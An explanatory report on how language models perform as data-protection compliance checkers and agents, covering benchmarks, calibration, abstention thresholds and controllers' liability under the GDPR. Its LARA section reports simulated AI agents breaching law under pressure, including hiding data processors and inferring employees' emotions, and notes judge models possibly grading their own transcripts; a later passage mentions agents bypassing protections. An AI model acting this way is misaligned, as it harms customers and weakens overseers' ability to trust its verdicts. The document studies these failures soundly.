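Two features of the design limit what the scores can show. The retrieval method searched a collection that included the benchmark's own labelled cases, and the paper describes no step that removes the tested case first. Even so, GPT-4o did no better on single lines with retrieval than without it. More importantly, every snippet in the collection has at least one violation label, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a method wrongly flags lawful code. The earlier test with unlawful requests had the same gap.

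The same three researchers built a companion called CompliBench for the data protection laws of Brazil, Singapore and Canada (Zhang, Ran and Tang, 2025, *Can Large Language Models Detect Real-World Android Software Compliance Violations?*). It again asks models first to locate suspicious code and then to name the articles. The final score rewards consistency across the two tasks and the three laws by combining scores with the harmonic mean and subtracting a further penalty for uneven results.

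Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest of six models with 0.33, GPT-4o scored 0.27, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 0.05. The score is not the share of answers a model got right. Gemini 2.5 Pro had agreed best with lawyers in the test on AI Act documentation, so a company can't choose a model for reviewing code by its results on prose.

*Many a Little Makes a Mickle* (June 2026), a study of data minimisation in Android code, had models write code rather than assess it. Leading models reproduced risky practices that are common in real apps. When the researchers added their guidelines to the request, every model they tested stopped producing them.

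### Simulated agents and model judges

Companies also let AI agents answer customers and handle their records. An agent's transcript is unusually good evidence because it records what the agent did. In May 2026, the research foundation Aithos introduced a tool called LARA in *No frontier model has acceptable levels of compliance*. It used LARA to test twelve leading models as agents in more than 3,000 simulated runs.

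The tool gives the agent a job, the usual software for it, such as email and customer records, and instructions it cannot follow without breaking a particular rule. Another model plays the user and steers the conversation towards the breach. Of the ten scenarios, four cover GDPR principles (transparency, data minimisation, purpose limitation and lawful processing) and six cover the EU AI Act. In one, an agent instructed to sell everyone an upgrade talks to an elderly customer who is worried about routine notifications from a device. In another, a manager asks the agent how engaged team members seem from their messages. Answering would mean inferring emotions at work, which the AI Act prohibits.

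After each run, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview read the whole conversation and the text of the rule, then decided whether the agent had complied. Human experts, including lawyers, reviewed the verdicts and changed those they thought wrong. The models' verdicts agreed with the experts' 96.7% of the time.

The humans reviewed existing verdicts, so 96.7% is the share they accepted. A reviewer who reads "fail" and a fluent justification before a long transcript will tend to accept the verdict, especially in a borderline case, which raises the figure. Measuring agreement properly would require lawyers to label a sample of transcripts without seeing the verdicts.

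The outcomes were also lopsided, which makes high agreement easier to reach. The average compliance rate of the twelve models ranged from 7% to 54%. In the scenarios with the elderly customer and the manager, every single run was a violation, so a judge that always answered "fail" would have been perfect there. Suppose that 80% of all runs were violations, which is the rate Aithos gives for the practices that the AI Act bans outright. Always answering "fail" would then agree with the humans 80% of the time, and kappa for the real judges would be:

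chance agreement = 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

kappa = (0.967 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.90

The judges did much better than they would have by always giving the same answer, so the imbalance alone does not explain the result. But they may still be less accurate on lawful runs, the rarer outcome. An error rate of 3.3% is about 100 runs in 3,000. If all 100 errors were among the 600 lawful runs, the judges would have wrongly judged one lawful run in six unlawful. The announcement gives only one figure for all runs, so the split is unknown.

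The three judges, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and a preview version of Gemini 3.1, are also among the tested agents that Aithos quotes, so each apparently graded its own transcripts along with the others'. A model might find its own reasoning more convincing than another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest compliance rate, 54%, and cast one of the three votes on its own transcripts. Its lead may be real, and the human review offers some protection, but rerunning the verdicts without each model's vote on itself would easily settle the question. Models that learned from similar texts may also misread a rule in the same way, in which case their agreement adds little evidence.

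The judges' task was easier than a compliance review in other ways. Aithos had designed each scenario around one rule and gave the judges its text, so they did not have to identify which rule applied. The transcript contained almost all the relevant facts, because the simulation had created them.

In LARA, models acting as agents often broke the law, but models acting as judges usually recognised the same breaches. Aithos had not told the agents to obey the law, and the model playing the user could read an agent's reasoning and look for ways around its objections. The agents' breach rates are therefore useful for comparing models under pressure, but do not predict how often an agent breaks the law in ordinary use.

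The same models served as both judges and agents, which suggests that the agents' failures were not mainly due to a lack of legal knowledge. A judge's prompt contains the law and asks about it, while an agent's prompt contains a sales target. In one GDPR scenario, a financial company told its agent never to disclose which partners process customers' data. Claude Opus 4.7 questioned the instruction in every run but still followed it in 8% of them. A company therefore cannot conclude that its customer service agent will behave lawfully because the underlying model judges transcripts well, or that a model would be useless for reviewing transcripts because it behaved badly as an agent.

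However, a model judge reviewing real transcripts would face a base-rate problem that LARA's scenarios avoid. Suppose Trolley's agent handles 10,000 conversations and breaks the law in 100 of them, and the judge misjudges 3.3% of the lawful conversations and 3.3% of the unlawful ones. It would flag about 97 of the breaches and 327 lawful conversations, so fewer than one flag in four would be right. If the judge's errors fell mainly on lawful conduct, as they might have in LARA, there would be several times as many false flags.

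## Confidence and the direction of errors

When fewer than one flag in four is right, reviewers must decide which flags to check first. A confidence score on each verdict would help if right verdicts tend to score higher than wrong ones. It also helps to know whether a checker more often raises false alarms or misses breaches, because reviewing its flags will not reveal the breaches it missed.

### What a confidence score should mean

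A checker is well calibrated if about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other confidence level. Researchers measure this by grouping the verdicts by stated confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy.

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 500 | 475 | 95% | 4 |
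| 90% | 300 | 225 | 75% | 15 |
| 80% | 200 | 100 | 50% | 30 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the share of verdicts in each group:

ECE = 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.2 × 30 = 12.5 points

The ECE doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low, so researchers often report overconfidence separately, as average confidence minus accuracy. Here that is 92.5% − 80% = 12.5 points, the same as the ECE, because the checker's confidence exceeds its accuracy in every group. A checker that was underconfident on easy items and overconfident on hard ones could have a large ECE but no overconfidence on average.

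Good calibration does not guarantee that the scores separate right verdicts from wrong ones. A checker that is right 80% of the time and attaches "80%" to every verdict has an ECE of zero, but its scores are useless for choosing what to review. The usual measure of separation is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Scores unrelated to correctness give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The checker in the table reaches 0.78, so its scores are fairly good for sorting verdicts, although its percentages are wrong.

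A developer can correct the confidence percentages by testing the checker on labelled contracts and replacing 99% with 95%, 90% with 75% and 80% with 50%. This leaves the ranking of the verdicts by confidence unchanged, so it cannot fix scores that fail to separate correct verdicts from incorrect ones.

### Where the number comes from

The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for a percentage or a phrase such as "high" along with its verdict. This works with any model, but the score is generated text, and models tend to round percentages as people do. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to estimate probabilities. Models that answer without a separate reasoning phase gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of cases, while reasoning models did so in 61.1%.

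A developer can also read the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. If the reply must start with "compliant" or "non-compliant", the probability of the chosen word can serve as the confidence score. Some providers do not release these probabilities. They are also hard to interpret for reasoning models, because a model that has just written "so the policy is compliant" will almost certainly repeat that word in its final answer. Token probabilities are less informative when averaged over a longer reply. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) reports a test in which average token probability reached an AUROC of 0.80 when calculated over the answer alone, and 0.64 when the surrounding text was included.

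The third method is to repeat the question. If seven of ten runs return "non-compliant", the confidence is 70%. Ten runs cost about ten times as much as one, and they reveal only errors that vary from run to run, so a model that learned outdated law may give the same wrong answer ten times.

### Too sure on hard questions

Michael and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on subjects including science, reading comprehension and logic. The models stated an average confidence of 88% but answered 79% of the questions correctly. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, where they answered only 58.6% correctly, but underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

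To vary only the difficulty, the researchers gave each model a person's sex and current age and asked it to guess the age at death and state the chance that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They calculated the real chance from US life tables. The models' stated confidence rose as the range widened, but less than the real chance did. On average, they stated 34.2% for the 1-year range, when the real chance was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, when it was 92.0%.

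If checkers behave the same way, they will be slightly underconfident about whether a policy names the controller and overconfident about whether a company's interests outweigh its customers'. Readers most need a warning on the second question.

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models estimated statistics such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes, and gave ranges meant to have a 95% chance of containing the true value. The ranges contained it 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Larger models did better: Claude Opus 4.5 reached 42.6%, against 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning effort produced wider ranges, but they did not consistently contain the true value more often. The researchers then used 30% of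 the answers to measure how much the ranges needed to be widened, and adjusted the rest accordingly. In most cases, this brought the share containing the true value close to 95%. Estimating a statistic differs from judging a contract, but the remedy is the same as for the checker in the table, and it also requires known answers.

Models are especially confident in answers that appear to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models an exam question with a proposed answer and asked how likely it was to be right. They placed the same answer, word for word, either in the model's earlier reply or in the user's message. The models rated their "own" answers up to 26% higher, which appears to be the average across the six models for confidence expressed in words. When models gave their confidence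 as a percentage, the average difference was 18 points. For Qwen3 30B, the difference in verbal confidence reached 46 points.

The researchers improved calibration by up to 26% with a simple change, putting the model's answer into the user's message before asking for its confidence. A compliance checker could do the same by opening a new conversation, pasting in the verdict on Trolley's policy as if a colleague had written it, and asking how likely it is to be right. The study used multiple-choice questions and models with at most 70 billion parameters, so a company should test the remedy on its own checker before relying on it.

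### Sixty cases in Indian contract law

No study appears to have measured calibration on data protection law itself. The closest legal test is *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* by John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), which covers Indian contract law. In early 2026 they tested ChatGPT, Perplexity and Meta AI on 60 short cases without names or dates. Each system had to give a verdict, the statute behind it and a confidence rating from 1 to 10. The high-confidence error rate is the share of all 60 cases in which a system gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of 9 or 10.

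| | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Perplexity (Sonar) | Meta AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right verdicts | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 | 41 of 60 |
| Right, cases 1–50 | 46 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 36 of 50 |
| Right, recently amended law | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Average confidence | 9.4 | 8.8 | 9.1 |
| High-confidence errors | 4 (6.7%) | 9 (15.0%) | 19 (31.7%) |
| All errors | 7 | 14 | 19 |

Meta AI gave all 19 of its wrong verdicts a confidence of 9 or 10, so a user who trusted only high scores would have caught none of them. At least 32% of its verdicts with those scores were wrong, a minimum that assumes all its right verdicts also scored 9 or 10. The same calculation gives minimums of 16% for Perplexity and 7% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's rate is low largely because it made only seven errors, but it was highly confident in four of them.

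The ten cases on amended law concern a 2018 statute that made it easier to force a party to carry out a contract. In one, a buyer hires a replacement without giving the seller notice and sues for the cost. The law requires at least 30 days' written notice, but Perplexity cited a seven-day period that does not exist. In another, Meta AI applied, with a confidence of 10, a 2022 Supreme Court ruling that the court had recalled in 2024. A checker that relies on the law before *EDPS v SRB* would make the same kind of mistake.

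Whether the amendment caused the lower scores is less certain. Accuracy was already falling over the earlier groups of cases. On the ten cases about damages and contract terms, which involve mostly older law, each system got one more right than on the cases under the amended law. One case in ten is too small a difference to support John and colleagues' explanation that the number of old judgments outweighs the new statute. They acknowledge they could not observe the cause.

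The confidence figures also reflect how the researchers asked. Their prompt told each system to act as a Supreme Court judge and give a "definitive verdict", with no option to answer that the law was unsettled. The researchers note that this may have raised the scores. Each system also rated its own verdict in the same reply, which is where Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the most overconfidence. The researchers tested consumer products, including Meta AI through WhatsApp, which did not reveal the underlying model. A company's checker with the statute in its prompt could behave quite differently.

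### Why checkers err in different directions

Checkers do not all err in the same direction. The models that Aryal and colleagues tested raised mostly false alarms about contradictions. Half of the models that Marino and colleagues tested graded technical files too generously. Li and colleagues' program prohibited practices when the account left out facts.

Part of the difference comes from the prompt. Asking a model to list contradictions implies that there are some, while asking whether a file covers a topic encourages a yes. Marino and colleagues wrote their prompts to reduce models' tendency to agree, but some models still scored too high. Including examples in the prompt can also change the balance between missed violations and false alarms. In *UDHRBench* (2026), where models judged whether AI answers respected human rights, Fanar missed 14 to 20 violations for every false alarm without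 examples and about five with them.

The direction of errors also depends on the task. A company writes its technical file to show that it complies, so a model that takes the text at face value will err towards finding compliance. An enforcement-style summary contains few facts in the company's favour, so a checker that requires a confirmed legal basis, as Li and colleagues' program does, will tend to classify the conduct as prohibited.

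The choice of reference labels can make the same answers look strict or lenient. If Aryal and colleagues had accepted borderline contradictions, for example, the models' precision would have been higher. Labels used in training can also affect the answers themselves. A model trained on a collection in which about three-quarters of the cases are "prohibited" can learn to choose that answer whenever it is unsure, because doing so scores well.

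Models also differ in the direction of their errors on the same task. In *UDHRBench*, Grok and Gemini, like Fanar, missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, while ChatGPT did the opposite. *PROBE* (2026) found an extreme case of false alarms. A model judging whether AI agents had broken the policies they had to follow flagged 159 of 207 cases, while human reviewers found violations in only 42. The model missed just 4 of those 42, but 121 of its 159 flags were wrong.

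A company can therefore learn whether a checker is too lenient or too strict only by testing it on the company's own documents and prompt. Moving the pass mark would correct a lenient grader such as o3 mini, but if a checker ranks documents poorly, moving the mark only exchanges one kind of error for the other.

### What each error costs

A false alarm takes up a lawyer's time, and if nobody questions the verdict, the firm may drop a useful product. When there are too many false alarms, staff start to skim the flags and may overlook real violations. False alarms can also harm the people whose data is involved, for example by stopping a pharmacy from sending a patient's allergy record to a hospital.

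A missed breach costs the firm nothing until somebody finds it, and the firm may then face a fine, claims for damages and the expense of rebuilding a system. But it harms the people affected from the start. If a checker wrongly approves Trolley's sale of location data, a broker knows where customers sleep and work, and the customers cannot object because nobody has told them.

A firm that tunes its checker to minimize its own costs will tend to accept too many missed breaches, because it pays for every false alarm but only for the breaches that are discovered. An authority that uses a checker to decide which firms to write to may prefer fewer, more certain flags, because each wrong accusation harms an innocent firm.

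### Answering only when sure

A checker can issue a verdict only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise abstain, passing the case to a person. The next table applies this to the 1,000 contract verdicts from the start of the section. The last column shows the result if the errors were spread evenly over the three levels of confidence.

| Verdicts issued | Number | Passed to a person | Wrong | Error rate | Wrong if confidence is uninformative |
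| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1,000 | 0 | 200 | 20% | 200 (20%) |
| 90% confidence or more | 800 | 200 | 100 | 12.5% | 160 (20%) |
| 99% confidence | 500 | 500 | 25 | 5% | 100 (20%) |

With informative scores, the company can cut the error rate among the verdicts issued from 20% to 5% by having a lawyer read half of the contracts. If the scores are uninformative, the same amount of reading leaves the error rate at 20%, as it would if the company chose the contracts at random.

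Abstention depends on the order of the scores, so it works here even though the stated percentages are too high to take literally. The 800 verdicts in the second row have an average stated confidence of 95.6%, which implies about 35 errors, but 100 of them are wrong.

Confidence scores can also be well calibrated but barely help to separate right answers from wrong ones. Alves and Vermeersch asked a small model, Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, to rate its own answers to more than 10,000 questions, nearly all on reading comprehension. Its ratings had an ECE of only 0.07 but took just eight different values. Almost all the answers were rated above 0.5, and 82% of those were right, compared with 80% of all answers. A classifier they trained on the model's internal state had a much worse ECE of 0.22, but 95% of the answers it scored above 0.5 were right, and these included 76% of all the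 right answers. Training the classifier required thousands of graded answers and access to the model's internals, and it worked less well on new kinds of questions.

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found the same weakness in a deployed product, a language model that runs on users' own devices. On factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100. The AUROC was 0.471, slightly worse than chance, so no threshold on these scores would help separate correct answers from wrong ones.

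### Where to set the threshold

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for when human review pays. Let q be the probability that a verdict is right, L the loss from a wrong one, c the cost of a review and r the chance that the result is still wrong after review. Accepting the verdict costs (1 − q) × L on average, and reviewing it costs c + r × L. Review is therefore cheaper when:

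q < 1 − r − c / L

Suppose a review costs Trolley €50 and its lawyer gets 5% of cases wrong. If wrongly passing a contract costs €10,000 on average, Trolley should review every pass whose probability of being correct is below 94.5%. If wrongly flagging one costs €500 in needless renegotiation, it should review only flags below 85%. So the same checker needs different thresholds for passes and flags. The threshold never exceeds 95%, however large the loss, because above that level the lawyer is wrong more often than the checker.

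This rule needs accurate probabilities, unlike the simple trade-off between errors and workload. The checker in the tables assigns 90% confidence to verdicts that are right 75% of the time, so Trolley would accept all its flags at that level without review. L should also include the harm to the people whose data is involved, which a firm's accounts leave out.

### When no answer is right

Abstention matters most when none of the available answers is correct. In *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026), Demir tested models in this situation using US case law. Each of 5,314 items shows a passage from a court opinion that cites a case, and the model picks which of five options states what the cited case decided. Demir replaced the right option with a wrong one in 1,670 items and added a sixth option, "none of these".

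Six language models still picked a wrong option in 38% to 86% of those items. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best at 38%, while GPT-6 Luna picked a wrong option in 67% and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 81%. These are small, cheap models at their lowest reasoning setting, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

Demir also tested decision models, which were introduced in September 2026 and return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong option in 30% of the items that had no right answer. But it also chose "none of these" in 26% of the items that had one, while every language model did so in fewer than 8%.

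Combining two kinds of model worked better than using either alone if wrong answers are much more harmful than needless reviews. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a decision model chose the same one, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all items. Needless reviews, in which a person received an item that had a right answer, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. If both errors count equally, Gemini alone is slightly better (18.4 + 3.0 = 21.4 against 9.4 + 12.7 = 22.1). If a wrong citation counts five times as much, the pair is clearly better (59.7 against 95). *Who judges the judges?* (2026) proposes using the same signal for compliance monitoring, sending a case to a person when several model judges disagree. Agreement is limited evidence that an answer is right, because both models chose the same wrong answer in 9.4% of Demir's items.

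*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a way for a company to choose its confidence threshold with some statistical protection. The method tests thresholds on labelled examples and keeps one only if the highest plausible error rate among the accepted answers is below a target. For a 5% target with 95% certainty, the company needs at least 59 accepted verdicts with no mistakes, since 0.95^59 is just under 5%, and more if it finds any mistakes. The guarantee covers only documents like the labelled ones, and a new judgment from the Court of Justice can invalidate it.

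A model can also be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated on one type of question. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a decision model sorting Portuguese requests had an expected calibration error of 0.045 overall but 0.312 on requests about dates and times. Similarly, a confidence threshold that works for a whole GDPR checklist may be safe for questions about contact details but unsafe for questions about legitimate interests, so the company should test it separately for each type of question.

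A low score also doesn't show why the model is uncertain. A lawyer can resolve an unclear point of law, but if the account omits a fact, as with Microsoft's policy update, a lawyer given the same account is no better off than the model. A useful abstention therefore names the missing fact, such as where Trolley's app and servers send the location data. Training does not necessarily make models better at abstaining. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* cites research in which training models to reason made them 24% worse at it on average.

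## When firms rely on a model's verdict

A company relies on a checker when it acts on the checker's verdict without working out the answer itself. For example, Trolley relies on its checker if it signs a contract because the checker passed it. If the contract is defective, the harm falls on customers who have never heard of the checker, and someone has to answer to them and to the supervisory authority.

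### The controller answers

Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires controllers to demonstrate compliance with the data protection principles, and Article 24 extends that duty to the whole regulation. The controller must take technical and organisational measures that suit its processing and the risks to people, and must update them where necessary. A compliance checker can be one of those measures, but it cannot take over the duty, because a program is not a person in law.

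The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) wrote in January 2026 that AI agents are not legal entities, even if the organisations using them try to blame them for errors, and that organisations remain responsible for how they use personal information. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, quotes Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, who said on 8 October that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". He was commenting on reports that agents had bypassed protections and reached outside systems. The ICO has not applied this principle to compliance checkers specifically, but there seems to be little reason to treat delegating a legal judgment more leniently than delegating an action.

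After hackers copied data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held in December 2023 that the data controller must prove its security measures were appropriate. It added that courts may not treat an expert's report as always necessary or always sufficient proof. Since even a human expert's report may not be enough, a firm can't rely on a model's verdict alone to prove that its measures were appropriate.

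If the authority asks Trolley why it thought its contract with the newsletter company was sound, a stored line that reads "compliant, 97% confident" shows only that Trolley asked a model. A useful record contains the version of the contract, the legal text in the prompt, the name and version of the model, the passages it quoted, and the name of the person who accepted the verdict, with their reasons. Someone at Trolley can then reconstruct and defend the judgment. Most of this is easy to store, but developers have to plan for it, because a vendor may replace the model next month and nobody will be able to rerun the old one.

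Favourable scores also give a company very little protection if they come from the company itself. Rijo (2026), in *DPIA*, reports that FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks as low in its own impact assessment and was still fined under Article 35. Rijo mentions no automated checker, but a model that fills in the same risk table from the company's own description would produce the same sort of evidence.

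### What the data protection officer can hand over

Many companies would give the checker to their data protection officer, whom Article 37 requires to have expert knowledge of data protection law and practice. The officer's tasks under Article 39 include advising the company and its staff, monitoring compliance, advising on impact assessments when asked, and dealing with the authority. The controller still makes the decisions and remains liable.

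Monitoring is the easiest of these tasks to share with software. Article 39(2) requires the data protection officer to have due regard to risk, and a checker that sorts 2,000 contracts lets the officer start with the worst. Advice is harder to delegate because Article 35(2) requires a controller that has a data protection officer to seek the officer's advice when carrying out an impact assessment. A manager who asks a model instead has skipped that step, even if the model's answer is good.

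Article 38 of the GDPR protects the data protection officer's independence. The company must provide the resources the officer needs and may not give instructions about how to perform the officer's tasks. If management sets the checker's confidence threshold and tells the officer to look only at what it flags, it has arguably given such an instruction. The officer also must not have a conflict of interests. The Court of Justice held in February 2023 that a conflict can exist when an officer's other duties involve determining the purposes and means of processing. For example, an officer who decides that a checker will search employees' emails for breaches would later have to monitor their own decision.

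### Fines and damages

The Court of Justice ruled in December 2023, in a case about the German property company Deutsche Wohnen, that an authority can fine a company only if the company broke the GDPR intentionally or negligently. But the court set a low bar for negligence. A company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct infringed the rules, whether or not it knew that it was breaking the GDPR, and the authority need not show that management knew about the conduct. A company that sells location data after promising not to share it is therefore unlikely to avoid a fine by arguing that a model approved the promise.

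Relying on a checker matters more to the size of the fine. Article 83(2) lists the factors an authority must weigh, and none of them mentions software. The table shows how an authority might weigh Trolley's use of a checker under four of these factors.

| Factor in Article 83(2) | Use that could help Trolley | Use that could hurt Trolley |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intention or negligence | It tested the checker on contracts its lawyers had read, and a lawyer read the doubtful ones | The checker flagged the breach and a manager went ahead anyway |
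| Technical and organisational measures | It checks regularly and knows which questions the checker handles badly | It ran the checker on the policy alone and never looked at the app |
| Steps to reduce the damage | It rechecked every similar contract within a week of finding the error | It kept using the same prompt after the first complaint |
| Approved codes and certification | None, unless the checker belongs to an approved scheme | None |

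The last row matters because vendors like to issue badges. Under Article 42, only an authority or an accredited body can issue a GDPR certificate, for at most three years, and even that certificate doesn't reduce the controller's responsibility. A software company's badge can at most count among the "other" factors that Article 83 leaves open. The first row creates an awkward incentive, because a log of ignored warnings is strong evidence of intention. A company that expects to ignore warnings is therefore safer without a log. An authority that wants companies to check themselves would have to give some credit for honest logs.

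Article 83 sets no fine for a breach of Article 24 itself, but a company that cannot demonstrate compliance with the data protection principles breaches Article 5, which carries the higher maximum fine.

Customers can also claim damages under Article 82, and the controller avoids liability only by proving that it is in no way responsible for the event that caused the harm. In April 2024 the Court of Justice applied this to juris, a German legal database company that kept sending a lawyer advertising after he had objected. The company could not avoid liability simply by blaming an employee who had failed to follow instructions. Blaming software that a company chose and configured itself seems an even weaker defence.

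Trolley could try to recover its losses from the vendor, but that depends on their contract, which may cap what the vendor owes. The vendor may also be a processor. Contracts contain employees' names and telephone numbers, and logs contain far more personal data, so a vendor that reads them on Trolley's behalf needs a separate processing contract. The *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), issued by Ireland's Data Protection Commission on 4 December, shows what such a contract should cover. It objects to plans by several technology companies to train models on private messages that users had opened to AI agents. The companies gave up those plans. The people who had written to those users would probably not have known that an agent was reading their messages. A checker that searches a company's mailboxes for evidence of breaches raises the same problem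 for everyone who has written to the company.

### Where checkers enter the work

Article 28(1) requires a controller to give personal data only to suppliers that offer sufficient guarantees. Large companies meet this duty with questionnaires about security and data protection, and suppliers send back answers, certificates and policies. A compliance-checking model reads these documents, marks the gaps and proposes follow-up questions. Other software fills in the questionnaire for the supplier, so one model may write answers that another model grades, without either having access to the supplier's servers.

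In contract triage, the checker sorts existing contracts into those that look complete and those that a lawyer should read. Companies also use models to draft impact assessments, which raises the problem of generic text described earlier. The same model can do both the drafting and the checking, often in the same product.

Few official figures cover these uses. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of EU companies with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. That figure includes every use, from translation to stock control, so it is only an upper limit on the share that use company-approved tools for compliance work. It may miss employees who paste contracts into a chatbot on their own initiative.

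Authorities have tools too, although many of these tools don't use a language model. In January 2024 the EDPB released a free program that inspectors and companies can use to record what a website does, including the cookies it sets. The consent banner detector that a researcher at the French authority helped develop uses a language model only to find the banner.

The ICO sees a place for well-designed agents that monitor and audit other systems, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's (2026) summary of its January report. On its page about these opportunities, the ICO calls data protection compliance a minimum threshold for every developer and deployer, so it presumably expects auditing agents to comply too.

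Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises large technology companies mostly through conversation. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary procedure in which companies present a planned product before launch, so that the Commission can influence the design. *DPC AI Insights Report*, the Commission's summary of 24 September, reports that most AI engagements between 2021 and 2025 ended in recommendations, and that the procedure led to improvements in legal bases, transparency, data minimisation and the protection of children. The Commission names legitimate interests as a legal basis for AI training as a particular focus. This is the sort of question on which a model's verdict is least dependable, and companies in the procedure got an answer from the body that enforces the law.

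That option cannot serve many firms. Linkomies's *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* gives the total as about 180 AI products and services in five years, and reports that AI took up 25% of the authority's engagement with controllers by May 2026. A shop that is unsure whether its newsletter contract complies is unlikely to get a meeting.

Models also create work for authorities. The law firm Matheson reports that complaints to the Irish authority rose by a record 45% in 2025, and that many complainants had used AI tools in their letters. A customer can now ask a chatbot whether Trolley broke the law and send the answer to the authority. If the chatbot's errors resemble those in the tests above, some of these letters cite the wrong article, while others describe a real breach that the customer would not otherwise have described.

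### The case for delegation

The best argument for a checker is that the realistic alternative is often no check. Suppose Trolley has 2,000 supplier contracts, of which 200 are defective, and its lawyer has time to read 200 a year. The lawyer recognises 95% of the defects in the contracts they read. A mediocre checker finds 80% of the defective contracts and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones, for a total of 160 correct flags and 180 false ones.

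| What the lawyer reads | Contracts read | Defective ones among them | Defects the lawyer confirms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A random selection | 200 | 20 | 19 |
| A random selection of the 340 flagged contracts | 200 | 94 | 89 |

The lawyer confirms nearly five times as many defects in the same number of hours, although more than half of the flags are false. Hassani and colleagues reported a cost of $0.27 per contract for GPT-4 Turbo, and at that price running the checker on all 2,000 contracts would cost $540. At the €50 per review assumed earlier, having a lawyer read them all would cost €100,000.

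Repeating a review with a model is also cheap. After the Court of Justice's 2025 ruling on coded data, a company could have used a model to search all its policies for recipients it had failed to mention. Few companies would pay a lawyer to reread every policy each time the Court decides a case.

Human reviewers are also inconsistent, as the graders of the AI Act files were. A company that sends half its contracts to a strict lawyer and half to a lenient one treats its suppliers unequally. A checker with a fixed prompt and little randomness applies the same standard to every supplier, at least until the vendor changes the model, but that standard can be wrong.

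The argument is weaker for the contracts that the checker passes. Trolley's checker passes 1,660 contracts, of which 40 (2.4%) are defective. Nobody would have read those 40 without the checker either, but passing them can still leave Trolley worse off because a pass changes what people do. A manager who might hesitate to send health data to a supplier whose contract nobody has read probably won't hesitate if the contract is marked "compliant". Trolley can avoid part of this problem by recording such contracts as "no defect found, not read by a person", which is more accurate and less reassuring.

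### When a reviewer improves on the model

Companies usually answer such worries by having a person approve each verdict. Whether this helps depends on two habits of the reviewer. Let a be the checker's accuracy, d the share of its wrong verdicts that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of its right verdicts that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Then:

final accuracy = a − a × w + (1 − a) × d

The reviewer improves the result only if (1 − a) × d is larger than a × w. The table uses a reviewer who corrects half of the wrong verdicts and overturns one right verdict in twenty.

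| Checker alone | Errors corrected | Errors added | Checker with reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 10 points | 4 points | 86% |
| 90% | 5 points | 4.5 points | 90.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 points | 4.75 points | 92.75% |
| 99% | 0.5 points | 4.95 points | 94.55% |

The same reviewer can improve the results of a weak checker and worsen those of a strong one. If the checker is 99% accurate, a reviewer with this catch rate improves the results only by overturning fewer than one in 198 correct verdicts. This applies only to the average over all verdicts. If the checker is 99% accurate on contact details and 70% accurate on legitimate interests, the company should have its reviewers check only the verdicts on legitimate interests.

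Experiments on other tasks fit this arithmetic. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that, on average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two did alone. The combination gained when the people were better than the system and lost when the system was better. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, and approving a verdict is a decision task. Few of the tasks studied resemble legal review, but the average result contradicts a company's assumption that adding a human reviewer must improve the outcome.

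The wording of a verdict affects how often reviewers correct it. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave three 2024 models the same 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They told the models to attach a phrase such as "I think" or "It's definitely" to each answer. Human annotators rated how certain GPT-4o's phrases sounded, and classifiers trained on those ratings did the same for the two Llama models.

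| Model | Share of firmly worded answers that were wrong |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% |

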